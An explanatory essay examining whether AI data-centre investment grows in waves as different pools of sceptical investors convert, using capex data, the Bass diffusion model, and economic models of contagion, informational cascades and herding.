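# Does AI investment come in waves as sceptics are converted?

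## What would it mean for AI spending to follow belief?

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) takes data centres, which are large buildings that house specialised chips and have their own cooling and power supply. Spending on them has risen several-fold since 2023. One explanation is that spending follows belief. On this account, investors, lenders and company executives stop doubting AI at different times, and spending climbs in waves because each newly convinced group adds money that earlier groups did not control. Other explanations are advances in the technology, sales, rivalry between companies, or the supply of chips and electricity.

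### What the money buys, and who releases it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capex was $155 billion in 2022 and should reach about $755 billion in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a single 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

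Companies pay for AI infrastructure well before it earns revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in the company's 2026 letter that it pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, and that much of its 2026 capex will earn revenue only in 2027 and 2028. Grid connections and permits can take several years. Companies also sign leases long before they move in. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as its 2031 financial year. Whoever approves such a contract is guessing at demand several years ahead, before any sales can confirm the guess.

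At a large listed company, the executives draw up the capex plan, the chief financial officer works out how to pay for it and the board approves it. Shareholders have no vote on the budget, but they can sell their shares. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Alphabet's shares rose after its earnings report, while Meta's dropped 9% in pre-market trading after it announced even higher spending with little revenue in sight. Lenders have more control because they can refuse to lend. Their decisions matter more as the sums grow. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing needs will cost between 2025 and 2028.

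### The hypothesis

If AI spending follows belief, the timing of an investment wave depends on when groups of sceptics convert, and its size depends on how much capital they control. A sceptic here is someone who controls or advises on capital and does not yet expect AI investment to return enough to justify funding it. Sceptics convert when they become willing to fund it, and a reversal is the opposite change. A capital pool is a body of money whose owners decide under similar rules, such as venture funds, corporate cash, or the money of bond buyers or small shareholders. An investment wave is a rise in the growth rate of investment that later slows or reverses.

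Suppose, using invented figures, that venture funds hold $300 billion and, once converted, put 20% a year into AI. Spending is then $60 billion a year. Companies with $1 trillion in cash convert next and also put in 20% a year, which raises annual spending to $260 billion. Bond buyers with $10 trillion convert last and put in only 3% a year, which raises it to $560 billion. Between conversions, spending is flat because constant enthusiasm gives constant spending. Growth needs new converts, so it stops once every group has converted, even if nobody has lost faith. Real spending would rise more smoothly, because the members of each group convert over months or years. The Bass model of how new products spread describes this gradual conversion mathematically.

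If willingness to spend is the only sign of conversion, then everyone who spends has converted and the hypothesis cannot fail. Testing it requires a measure of belief that does not depend on the spending itself, such as surveys, public statements, the interest rates lenders charge, or share price reactions.

### Where the idea comes from

No single paper seems to state the hypothesis in this form. It combines ideas from several fields, the oldest of which is marketing. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass assumed that the timing of a consumer's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and tested this on sales of eleven consumer durables. The model predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. But approving a data centre is very different from buying a household appliance, and an investor who waits too long may miss the profits.

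In *Stock Prices and Social Dynamics*, the economist Robert Shiller (1984) similarly argued that investing is a social activity, so fashions should affect share prices much as they affect food or clothing. His Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2013), comes closest to the hypothesis. It defines a bubble as enthusiasm that spreads from person to person, set off by news of rising prices, and draws in "a larger and larger class of investors". But those investors join partly out of envy and "despite doubts about the real value of the investment", so they have converted only in the sense that they are willing to pay, without having been persuaded. Shiller (2017) conceded that he knew of no controlled experiment proving that popular stories cause economic swings.

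Histories of technology booms also show investment rising and then falling. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) draws on Carlota Perez's history of technological revolutions, in which financial capital runs ahead of productive use during a frenzy phase. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, likened the AI boom to earlier ones that ended in falling investment and recession.

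Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expected investment to speed up once "relevant actors" had "woken up" to AI's economic and strategic potential. His simulation doesn't model how they wake up. It assumes a single awakening, which happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Under the conversion hypothesis, each pool wakes up at a different date.

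### Believing in the profits and believing in AGI

Either of two beliefs can lead a sceptic to fund AI. Commercial belief is the belief that AI investment will earn a good return. AGI belief is the belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, is near. A bank can expect office software to earn enough to repay its loan and still think AGI is a fantasy. An investor can just as coherently expect AGI soon but refuse to invest because competition will wipe out the profits. Bears quoted in The Star's *AI uncertainty is rising, so is investor conviction* (2026) already expect cheap open-source models, most likely Chinese, to draw customers away from the expensive ones.

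David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, applied this distinction to companies. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were spending to get existing models adopted, while for Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave "the only objective that can explain this strategy is AGI". But AGI is not the only possible explanation for Oracle, which also has an ordinary commercial reason to build. As Wachter and Wachter note, it expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $67 billion the year before. We can seldom tell from spending alone which belief motivated it.

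Some lenders may not need an opinion about AI at all. Hyperscalers have investment-grade credit ratings, and Van Nieuwerburgh explains that long leases with such tenants make data centres attractive to lenders and institutions. A pension fund that buys debt backed by Meta's rent only has to believe that Meta will pay the rent. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because large amounts of this money can arrive without anyone changing their mind about the technology.

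### The rival explanations

The simplest rival is that AI got better and companies responded. Wachter and Wachter built a formal version, in which AI productivity jumps unexpectedly and firms rush to install the capital that the jump has made worthwhile. A firm's desired stock of AI capital, K*, is

K* = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α)), where Ω = (1 − π) + π × e^((1 − α)ξ)

Here z is current productivity, α is capital's share of output, r is the return investors require, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, π is the probability of another jump in the next period, and e^ξ is the factor by which a jump multiplies productivity. Desired capital rises in proportion to z. They calculate that the jump must have multiplied productivity by about 2.7 to justify the investment projected for 2027.

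The 2.7 figure assumes that the last dollar invested breaks even. It is therefore the change in productivity implied if the companies are right, and an equal surge of spending driven only by optimism would produce the same figure. Belief also enters the equation, through π. If α is one third and firms go from thinking another jump impossible to giving it even odds, desired capital rises by 78% with no change in today's technology. The model differs more sharply from the conversion hypothesis on finance. Wachter and Wachter assume that funding adjusts without friction, so sceptics never hold up a project.

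A second rival explanation is that spending follows revenue. Jassy wrote that Amazon's investment of about $200 billion in 2026 was not "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made one of those commitments, worth over $100 billion. But Goswami cites an estimate that external funding covered 75% of OpenAI's operating costs. An order from such a customer therefore depends partly on its investors' belief.

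Competition could produce the same spending with much less conviction. Goswami describes a prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best move leaves all of them worse off. A company that holds back while its rivals build may lose its place in the industry if AI succeeds, whereas a hyperscaler can survive the losses from building too much. Each company therefore builds, whatever it expects the others to do. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told the BBC in November 2025 that the surge had "elements of irrationality", and Alphabet then planned to roughly double its capex in 2026. This example is only suggestive, because Pichai could doubt the market and still be confident in Alphabet.

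The remaining possible explanation is that demand and the willingness to pay already exist, and spending rises as fast as the supply of chips, substations and permits allows. Jassy reported that Amazon had customers it could not serve because of capacity limits. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power the binding constraint in many places, but he says capital is in limited supply too, so sceptics who withhold it could still be slowing spending.

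### Why the explanations overlap

A technical milestone (a dated, public advance in what AI systems can do) may increase spending by converting people, who see what a new model can do, revise their opinions and sign contracts for data centres. Revenue can also change investors' minds. One investment chief told Axios' *What Wall Street needs to regain its AI confidence* (2025) that investors needed to see "actual revenue" to feel better about AI. In a footnote, Davidson allowed that AI companies might reinvest their sales, or that impressive demonstrations might attract outside money.

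Spending also affects belief, because it buys the computing power behind the next milestone and because investors' money turns up as a cloud company's sales. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a related loop, in which investors overestimate the return on AI capital and high valuations speed up investment. If enough capital is in place before disappointing results correct the error, the economy stays permanently richer in capital. Belief drives spending in this model, but all investors share the same belief, so there are no holdouts to convert and no succession of pools. Evidence that optimism raises investment would therefore support Caballero's model as much as the conversion hypothesis, which differs in claiming that groups come round at different times and that this timing shows up in the spending.

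### What would tell them apart

The predictions below are deductions from the logic of each account, and none comes from a published test.

| Account | How capital pools enter | Delay after a milestone | If belief falls while capability rises | Forecasters' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | One after another, least doubtful first | Different for each pool, often long | New commitments fall | Too low while pools convert, too high afterwards |
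| Milestones | Together | Short and similar for all | Spending keeps rising | Either way, depending on the news |
| Revenue and orders | As orders require | Depends on sales | Spending holds while orders hold | Either way, depending on sales |
| Competition | Rivals' cash first, then debt | Short after a rival's move | Spending holds until a major rival cuts | Too low if analysts ignore rivals' reactions |
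| Supply | As capacity becomes available | Depends on deliveries | Spending holds while a backlog remains | Too high when deliveries slip |

The order of entry is weak evidence, because companies spend their own cash first and borrow when it runs short, so cash followed by debt fits nearly every row. Interest rates are more useful. If lenders have become more willing, lending should grow while rates hold steady or fall, whereas rates should rise if borrowers simply need more money. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, against 6.1 for other borrowers. Those lenders were evidently willing, but a comparison between sectors can't show that they used to be less willing. The paper also notes that share prices imply unusually large profits from AI, while loan terms treat it as an average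 risk. Lenders and shareholders may well believe different things, but lenders have little reason to price in very large profits even if they expect them, because they earn only the interest.

Companies pay out cash long after they decide to spend it, so the delay after a milestone is best measured to the date of the contract or of the company's spending forecast, known as guidance. Even then, milestones come so often that almost any increase in spending follows one closely. It would be better evidence that spending follows belief if different pools increased their spending at different times after the same milestone.

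The hypothesis is easiest to test when belief falls while the technology improves. In June 2026 AI shares sold off amid worries about returns and Chinese competition, along with tensions between the United States and Iran, according to Vontobel's *Reality check for artificial intelligence*. UBS's *Volatility in AI and tech do not derail the investment thesis* noted that Oracle's shares fell 8.5% after it announced higher capex than analysts expected and said it would issue new shares to cover part of it. Oracle's later spending is a fairer test than Amazon's because Oracle was asking shareholders for money, whereas a company with ample cash can ignore unhappy shareholders. Any effect would still take time to appear in total spending, since the hyperscalers would remain bound by leases they have already signed. The bond manager PIMCO counts $822 billion of future leases that are not yet on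 their balance sheets.

Forecasts have so far been too low. Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs finding that analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, and that it grew by more than 50% each time. PIMCO reports that the average forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $480 billion to nearly $690 billion during that year. Analysts who extrapolate from the pools already committed would guess too low each time a new pool arrived, but analysts who stay close to cautious company guidance would also guess too low. Luck alone would produce three low forecasts in a row one time in eight, if high and low errors were equally likely and independent. The conversion hypothesis also predicts that forecasters who have learned to expect surges should start to guess too high once the last large pool has come in, which guidance-following does not obviously predict.

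## How does the Bass diffusion model turn conversions into a wave?

The conversion hypothesis needs an equation to predict when spending should speed up or slow down. The Bass model provides one, though it was designed for products and applies imperfectly to investors. Its inputs are M, the total number of people who will ever convert; p, the rate at which they convert independently; and q, the strength of imitation.

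### The equation

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass gave the influence of earlier buyers an exact form: the chance that someone who has not yet bought will buy now rises in a straight line with their number. For investors, let F be the share of M that has converted. Each remaining sceptic then converts at a yearly rate of p + qF. The p part stays the same throughout and covers investors who make up their own minds, perhaps after trying a product or reading a company's accounts. The qF part starts at zero and grows as others convert. Since a share 1 − F is still sceptical, the share of the pool that converts per year is

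dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

As F rises, the first bracket grows and the second shrinks. In a group of 1,000 investors with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, once 100 have converted, the other 900 convert at 6.8% a year, or 61 a year. Once 460 have converted, the rate is about 20% and 540 sceptics remain, so 111 convert a year. Once 800 have converted, the rate is 33%, but only 200 sceptics remain, so conversions fall to 67 a year.

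Multiplying out the brackets gives p + (q − p)F − qF², a curve that rises and then falls as F increases. Its top is at F = (q − p)/(2q). Liu (2002), in *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications*, works through the algebra and gets

peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

peak rate = M(p + q)² / (4q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. There is a peak only if q is larger than p. If p is larger, adoption is fastest on the first day and declines from then on, a pattern that Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, associate with blockbuster films.

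*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and found average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q across consumer products and similar innovations. With these values, the peak arrives after 6.2 years, when 46% of the pool has converted, and the peak rate is 11% of M a year. In a pool of $1 trillion, owners of about $111 billion would be converting per year at the peak. Having fewer early believers delays a wave much more than it shrinks it. If p were ten times smaller, the peak would take 12.6 years to arrive, but the peak rate would still be 9.7% of M a year.

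Individual products vary a great deal around these averages. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) studied 32 household durables. Those whose sales had peaked took 19.6 years on average to reach the peak, with the electric knife taking 2 years and the dishwasher 49. All 32 were successes, and Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on past successes will be too favourable, because researchers know little about how sales of failed products develop.

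### From converted investors to spending

The equation gives the rate of conversion, but capex also depends on what converts do with their money. Some spend a similar amount every year, like a company with an annual AI budget. Capex from this group is proportional to F, which follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off once everybody has converted. Others make a single adjustment, like a pension fund that moves 5% of its portfolio into data-centre debt and then stops. Capex funded by this group is proportional to dF/dt, so it rises until the conversion rate peaks and then falls towards zero, even if no convert becomes a sceptic again.

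Real data centres are somewhere in between, because equipment wears out. Suppose that converts build up a stock of equipment once and then replace a fifth of it each year, which is plausible for chips. With the consumer-product values of p and q, yearly spending would peak at about 23% of the final stock and settle at 20%, a barely noticeable drop. If they replaced only 5% a year, as they might for buildings, spending would peak at 13.5% and settle at 5%, a fall of more than 60%. After the same wave of conversions, chip sales could therefore level off while construction slumps.

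### Growth in a single wave can only slow

Growth here means the percentage increase in spending. It follows from the equation as

growth if converts spend every year = p/F + q − p − qF

growth if converts spend once = q − p − 2qF

Both expressions get smaller as F rises. With the consumer values and yearly spending, growth is 138% from the first year to the second, then 77%, 55%, 42% and 33% in the following years. The amount added each year still rises over that period, from 4.9% of M to 10.8%, so a chart in dollars would look like an accelerating boom. With one-off spending, the growth rate starts at 35% a year, falls to zero at the peak and ends at −41%.

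We can test this against real data. If the percentage growth of AI spending ever speeds up, a single pool with fixed p, q and M cannot account for it.

The test only works on spending that started from nothing. Hyperscalers were building data centres long before they built them for AI, and a steady base of older spending makes a new wave's early growth look slower. Suppose a company spends a steady 100 a year on ordinary computing. A pool that will spend 500 a year on AI once fully converted then begins to convert, with p = 0.02 and q = 1.2, and its members keep spending every year after they convert. Total spending grows by 19%, 46%, 68% and 51% in the first four years, so the growth rate rises until the third year although only one pool is converting. Anyone applying the test to total capex has to subtract the older spending first, and companies seldom publish the split.

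### A second pool

Growth can also speed up because another pool starts to convert. In an invented example, a pool of 100 units starts converting four years before a pool of 500. Both have p = 0.02 and q = 1.2, and converts spend every year in proportion to their capital. With q about three times the consumer average, each pool goes from 10% to 90% converted in three and a half years. That is fast, but household products have also been spreading faster. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, estimated that the same rise took 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980.

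| Year | Converted in the small pool | Converted in the large pool | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | |
| 2 | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 | 289% |
| 3 | 38.3 | 0 | 38.3 | 161% |
| 4 | 68.2 | 0 | 68.2 | 78% |
| 5 | 87.9 | 18.8 | 106.8 | 57% |
| 6 | 96.1 | 73.3 | 169.4 | 59% |
| 7 | 98.8 | 191.5 | 290.3 | 71% |
| 8 | 99.6 | 340.8 | 440.5 | 52% |

Without the large pool, growth in years 5 to 8 would have been 29%, 9%, 3% and 1%. An observer in year 4 who saw growth fall from 161% to 78% might have expected the boom to fade, which would have been correct for the small pool but badly wrong for total spending. If converts spent only once, the swings would be wider, with spending growing by 29%, 62%, 93% and 24% over the same four years and then dropping by a third in year 9.

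The result depends heavily on when the large pool starts. If it starts after three years instead of four, annual growth from year 2 onwards is 161%, 127%, 85%, 78% and 53%. The growth rate falls every year, so the two pools look like one. A steadily falling growth rate can therefore come from several overlapping pools.

Faster growth also doesn't prove that a new pool has arrived, because p and q may change. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generalised Bass model from 1994 that multiplies the conversion rate by a factor for price changes and other influences. A sharp fall in the cost of running AI, or an impressive new AI model, could raise that factor and speed up conversion within a single pool.

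### Why early data do not reveal the size of the wave

Forecasters most want to know M, because it sets the height of the plateau, but M has almost no effect on the early part of the curve. The large pool in the example above could be ten times larger, at 5,000 units, and still start at the same pace if p were 0.002 and q were 1.182. Total spending in year 6, two years after that pool begins to convert, would then be 177 instead of 169, while the eventual plateau would be 5,100 instead of 600.

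The reason is that M affects the pace only by running out. While few investors have converted, there are plenty of sceptics left whether the pool is large or huge. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* makes this precise for the case where p is zero. The 2019 paper rearranges the equation into

M = qN / (q − r)

where N is the amount converted so far and r is its current growth rate. Growth starts at q, and as long as it stays there the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Suppose 100 units have converted and growth began at 40% a year. If growth has slipped to 39%, the formula puts M at 4,000. If it has slipped to 38%, M is 2,000. An error of one percentage point in measured growth halves or doubles the answer.

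Fitting the curve by computer does not remove the problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined twelve innovations and ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly true. Under realistic conditions, the standard fitting method could put M 20% too low and q 30% too high. The estimate of M, the ceiling, was often close to the last adoption figure observed, and it rose by about 5% for each 10% increase in observed adoption. Making the model more flexible made this drift worse. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is, so forecasters can't apply a standard correction.

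Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that the difficulty comes from the data, so a better fitting method would not remove it. They showed that no unbiased estimator, meaning a method that is right on average, can estimate M accurately until the number of adopters reaches roughly M^(2/3). For a million potential buyers, that is about 10,000, or 1%. Growth by imitation starts so slowly that reaching 1% takes about two thirds of the time to the peak. For 1,000 institutional investors, the same rule of thumb gives 100, or 10%, though the proof strictly applies only to very large populations. The wait is shorter when more people convert independently.

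They also checked the argument on records of flu seasons, using a closely related model of epidemics. About half of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak were still wrong about its height by more than 50%. When they gave the model the true size of the affected population, only about one forecast in ten was that far off. The strength of imitation was easy to estimate early, and nearly all the uncertainty came from M.

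*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) collects cases where S-shaped curves misled forecasters. One paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million total infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times higher. Predictions that world oil production was about to peak have failed for decades. Such fits typically place the turning point close to the present, so a forecaster who refitted a single wave to AI capex every year might predict an imminent slowdown every time.

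Sandberg and colleagues also point out that if early and late adopters behave differently, data on the early ones contain no information about when the late ones will come or how many there are. This matters even more for the conversion hypothesis. Venture funds and bond buyers have different rules and appetites for risk, so even a perfect record of how venture funds converted might not help predict how bond buyers will.

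Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating M separately. Lilien and colleagues recommend using, for instance, a survey of buyers' long-term intentions to estimate M, and sales data only for p and q. Baek and colleagues forecast COVID-19 cases in American counties by estimating the affected population where infections had already peaked and applying the results to similar places. For investors, one could add up the money in each pool that the owners' rules would allow to be invested in AI. That total would be an upper limit on M, since some sceptics may never convert.

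### Where investors differ from shoppers

A model of dishwasher sales can treat every buyer alike because a household buys only one, but investors differ enormously in size. Amazon alone accounts for more than a quarter of the capex expected from the five largest hyperscalers in 2026, and a single decision by its board can move the total more than thousands of small investors could. If F measures converted capital, the equation assumes that a firm's influence on others is proportional to its money and that large and small firms convert at the same pace, though neither has to be true. The smooth curve is also an average over many people. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Niu (2002) in which individuals convert at random, and its results match the Bass curve only as the population becomes very large. Spending by five companies may rise in jumps that are weak evidence about p or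 q. The model suits small shareholders and bond funds better, because there are many of them.

The standard equation also assumes that everyone can influence everyone else, and that the influence is always favourable. Nobody who has converted ever goes back. A version that Langrené and colleagues attribute to Guarnera and Sebastiani (2019) subtracts a term for adopters who leave. Without its random disturbances, that version is

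dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where μ is the yearly rate of reversal. With p = 0.02, q = 1.2 and μ = 0.2, the converted share levels off at 84% instead of 100%. It doesn't fall, because new conversions eventually balance the departures. A constant trickle of reversals therefore lowers the plateau but can't produce a crash. For that, μ has to rise, either because investors who lose faith discourage others or because bad news reaches all of them at once. The basic model treats belief in a boom as something that can only spread, which makes it a poor guide to how booms end.

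The third difficulty is that M depends on the technology. M for dishwashers is roughly the number of kitchens, but for AI it depends on what investors think the systems will be able to do. A system that can replace an office worker justifies far more data centres than one that drafts emails. Marketing researchers have versions of the model for this. *Forecasting* (2020) describes one by Guseo and Guidolin in which M changes as knowledge of the innovation spreads. In Norton and Bass's 1987 version, each new generation of a product adds its own buyers and takes others from the generation before.

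An increase in M can restart a wave that was nearly over. In a pool of 100 units with p = 0.02 and q = 1.2, once 90 units have converted, the remaining 10 convert at a combined rate of 11 units a year, and spending grows at a rate of 12%. If a better AI model then leads these investors to double the total they are willing to commit, M becomes 200, conversions rise to 62 units a year, and the growth rate jumps to 68%, even though no new investors have entered. On a chart of total spending, this would be hard to distinguish from the arrival of a second pool, so the evidence has to show who is providing the money. A larger M can come from companies that were already building, whereas a second pool brings in lenders or shareholders who had stayed out.

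## Why might investors convert in groups rather than one by one?

In the Bass model, q measures how strongly new conversions follow earlier ones, but not why. Investors might persuade one another, copy one another or fear being left behind. They might also have no influence on each other and react to the same news at different speeds.

### The same news, different doubts

Suppose, with invented figures, that three investors will fund AI only if they expect a return of at least 10% a year. At the start they expect 6%, 2% and −4%. Every year all three read the same news, which points to a return of 20%, and they never meet or watch each other. Each gives their starting opinion as much weight as five years of news. After t years, an investor who started at x₀ expects a return of

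(5x₀ + 20t) / (5 + t)

This is the standard Bayesian rule for combining a prior opinion with noisy evidence, and Caballero uses a continuous version of it for beliefs about AI. The first investor reaches 10% after two years, the second after four and the third after seven. More generally,

years to conversion = n(T − x₀) / (s − T)

where n is the weight of the starting opinion in years of news, T is the return the investor requires and s is the return that the news points to. Doubt is only one reason for a late conversion. If the first investor required 15% instead of 10%, the wait would be nine years instead of two. If the second were twice as stubborn, with n = 10, it would be eight years instead of four.

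Similar rules and required returns may be enough to explain why whole pools of investors convert together. Pension fund managers share both, so the same news should convince many of them at about the same time, and venture funds well before them. A burst of good news can also bring conversions closer together. If the news in year three suggested a return of 50%, the second investor would convert in year three instead of year four, and the third in year four instead of year seven.

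### Word of mouth

In his 1984 paper, Shiller observed that investors spend much of their leisure time discussing investments and gossiping about other people's gains and losses. If such talk converts people, the result is contagion, meaning conversion caused by other people's conversion or gains and not by evidence about the technology. Shiller and Pound (1986), in *Survey Evidence on Diffusion of Interest Among Institutional Investors*, looked for it among professionals. They borrowed a model from the study of epidemics:

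dI/dt = (b − g)I + u

I is the total interest in a share, b is the rate at which interested people interest others, g is the rate at which interest fades, and u is interest from outside sources such as news stories. If b is larger than g, interest keeps growing after the news stops.

One survey compared investors in ten boom shares, which had risen steeply and were expensive relative to earnings, with investors in ten random shares. It was sent to 216 institutions that held one of these shares, and 71 returned usable questionnaires. Of the investors in the random shares, 67% said their first interest came from a systematic search through many shares, by them or someone else, compared with 25% of those in the boom shares. Investors in the boom shares had talked to 21 people about the share on average, against 7 for the others. They were also more likely to say that another investment professional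 had sparked their interest (75% against 53%). Interest halved in about six months. A later article, *Survey evidence on diffusion of interest and information among investors*, extended the survey to individual investors and again found that direct conversation mattered a great deal.

The survey found that professionals mostly heard about shares from other professionals, which is a plausible reason for investors to convert in groups. It is much weaker as evidence of contagion. Shiller and Pound's estimates of b were so high that they called them "wildly implausible". Five of the nine boom companies with survey responses had also doubled their earnings in two years, which gave investors an ordinary reason to take an interest in them and talk about them. Shiller and Pound accepted that genuine news probably explained part of the difference between the groups. A companion analysis, *Speculative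 Behavior of Institutional Investors*, found that both groups described their strategy in terms of what a company was really worth rather than which shares were becoming popular.

Word of mouth can also mislead, because people prefer to talk about their successes. Such stories help to inflate the bubbles that Shiller described. The Japan Times' *Speculative bubbles without financial markets* (2012) adds that after a crash the same process spreads bad news. In a 2021 paper on "moonshots" and investment booms, David Hirshleifer and Joshua Plotkin modelled companies that decide in turn whether to adopt a risky project after seeing how earlier adopters fared. In their model, failures are more likely to stay hidden than successes, and the companies do not allow for this. If 20% of projects succeed and everyone hears about every success but only one failure in eight, the success rate appears to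 be 67%. Booms in the model can collapse or last forever. The bias should be strongest where failures are easiest to hide, as in private companies, and weaker where the law requires audited accounts.

### An epidemic of opinions

Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2016), in *Understanding Booms and Busts in Housing Markets*, built a full model of contagious belief. Optimists expect housing to become more valuable. Firm sceptics are confident that it won't, and a large undecided group doesn't expect it to either but is much less sure. (In the terms used for AI here, only the optimists have converted.) People meet at random, and those who are less certain sometimes adopt the opinion of those who are more certain. In one version, the share of optimists, o, changes each month according to

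next month's o = o + 0.106 × o × v − 0.005 × s × o

where v is the undecided share and s is the share of firm sceptics. The first product counts undecided people whom optimists win over, and the second counts optimists whom sceptics win over.

In Burnside and colleagues' model of the housing market, optimists start as about three people in a million. They reach 34.5% of the population in the twelfth year and then dwindle to nothing, although nobody has learned anything about housing. They disappear because the sceptics are more certain, by less than half a percent on the model's measure of uncertainty. If the optimists are more certain by the same margin, everyone eventually becomes an optimist. The early years look almost identical in the two cases.

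In the version of the model where optimism dies out, house prices peak about a year before the number of optimists does, because buyers foresee that they will later have to sell to sceptics. If AI investors think ahead in the same way, AI shares could start falling while the number of converts is still growing. A fall in share prices would therefore be poor evidence that converts are becoming sceptics again.

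Burnside and colleagues found 62 housing booms in 25 countries between 1970 and 2012, and busts followed 33 of them within six months. This nearly even split fits a model in which the outcome depends on who turns out to be right. Their better evidence is American homeowners' own estimates of what their homes were worth. As prices rose, the average estimate moved away from the median, as one would expect if a growing minority became very optimistic while most people didn't. One could run a similar check for AI by seeing whether forecasts spread out or all rise together as spending grows.

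Their model assumes that no useful evidence arrives for years. This is reasonable for long-run house prices but much less so for AI, where investors can try each new model and read companies' accounts every quarter. Contagion could still happen, but investors would weigh what others tell them against the new evidence.

### Copying decisions without knowing the reasons

Investors can influence each other without talking. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The person with the one tip for A happens to choose first and goes there. The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B. That leaves only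 the 51% chance that A is better, so they also pick A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this goes wrong. An informational cascade starts when it is rational for people to follow earlier decisions whatever their own information suggests. If good and bad investments are equally common and each investor's private information is right with probability a, the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is

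(2 − a)(1 − a) / (2(1 − a + a²))

If each investor's own information is right 70% of the time, a long line of investors ends up wrong about 25% of the time. Watching the others barely helps, since a single investor with no one to copy would be wrong 30% of the time. If 100 investors shared their information openly, they would almost never be wrong. Cascades also start early. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate for a similar model that, on average, fewer than four people act on their own information before a cascade begins.

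A boom that began as a cascade could involve thousands of investors and still depend on the little that the first few knew. Everyone in the cascade can work this out, so a modest piece of public news may be enough to reverse it. In the Bass model, by contrast, adopters never change their minds.

The model fits some pools of AI investment much better than others. It assumes that investors see what others decide but not why, and that each decision is a yes or no. Large technology companies publish the size of their budgets and explain them to shareholders every quarter, so other investors learn much more than a yes or no. The model is a closer fit for a small lender invited to join a data centre loan, which can see that a large bank has signed but can't see the bank's analysis.

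The original models also fix the order of decisions, whereas real investors can wait. Waiting lets them learn from others without risking their own money, but if everyone waits, there is nothing to learn. Once a few large investors move, many of the others may follow at once. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in a 2021 review that models that let people choose when to act help explain booms and busts in investment.

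### Investing without being convinced

Some sceptics may invest without changing their minds. In a 2007 paper, *Technological Innovation and Real Investment Booms and Busts*, Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer showed that rational people can invest heavily in a new technology even when they all know it will lose money on average. They do so because they compete for scarce things, such as homes in good areas, whose prices depend on how rich everyone else is.

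Investors may buy in together because they fear ending up poorer than their peers, even if they expect to lose money. For example, an investment that multiplies money by 2.5 one time in four and otherwise loses 55% of it will lose about 4% on average. If everyone else puts all their money into it and it succeeds, an investor who stayed out has only 40% as much money as the others and can afford 40% as much of anything scarce. If it fails, that investor is richer than everyone else. People who dread falling behind more than they would enjoy getting ahead will join in, and their reason to do so gets stronger as more of their peers invest. On a chart this would look just like contagion, but the investors would still say in a survey that they expected to lose money.

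Professional managers have a related motive. Scharfstein and Stein, cited by both Banerjee and Bikhchandani et al., showed that managers may copy others to protect their reputations. A mistake does less damage to a manager's career if others made it too. Both motives would lead investors to convert in groups, since pension managers compare their results with those of other pension managers, not venture funds.

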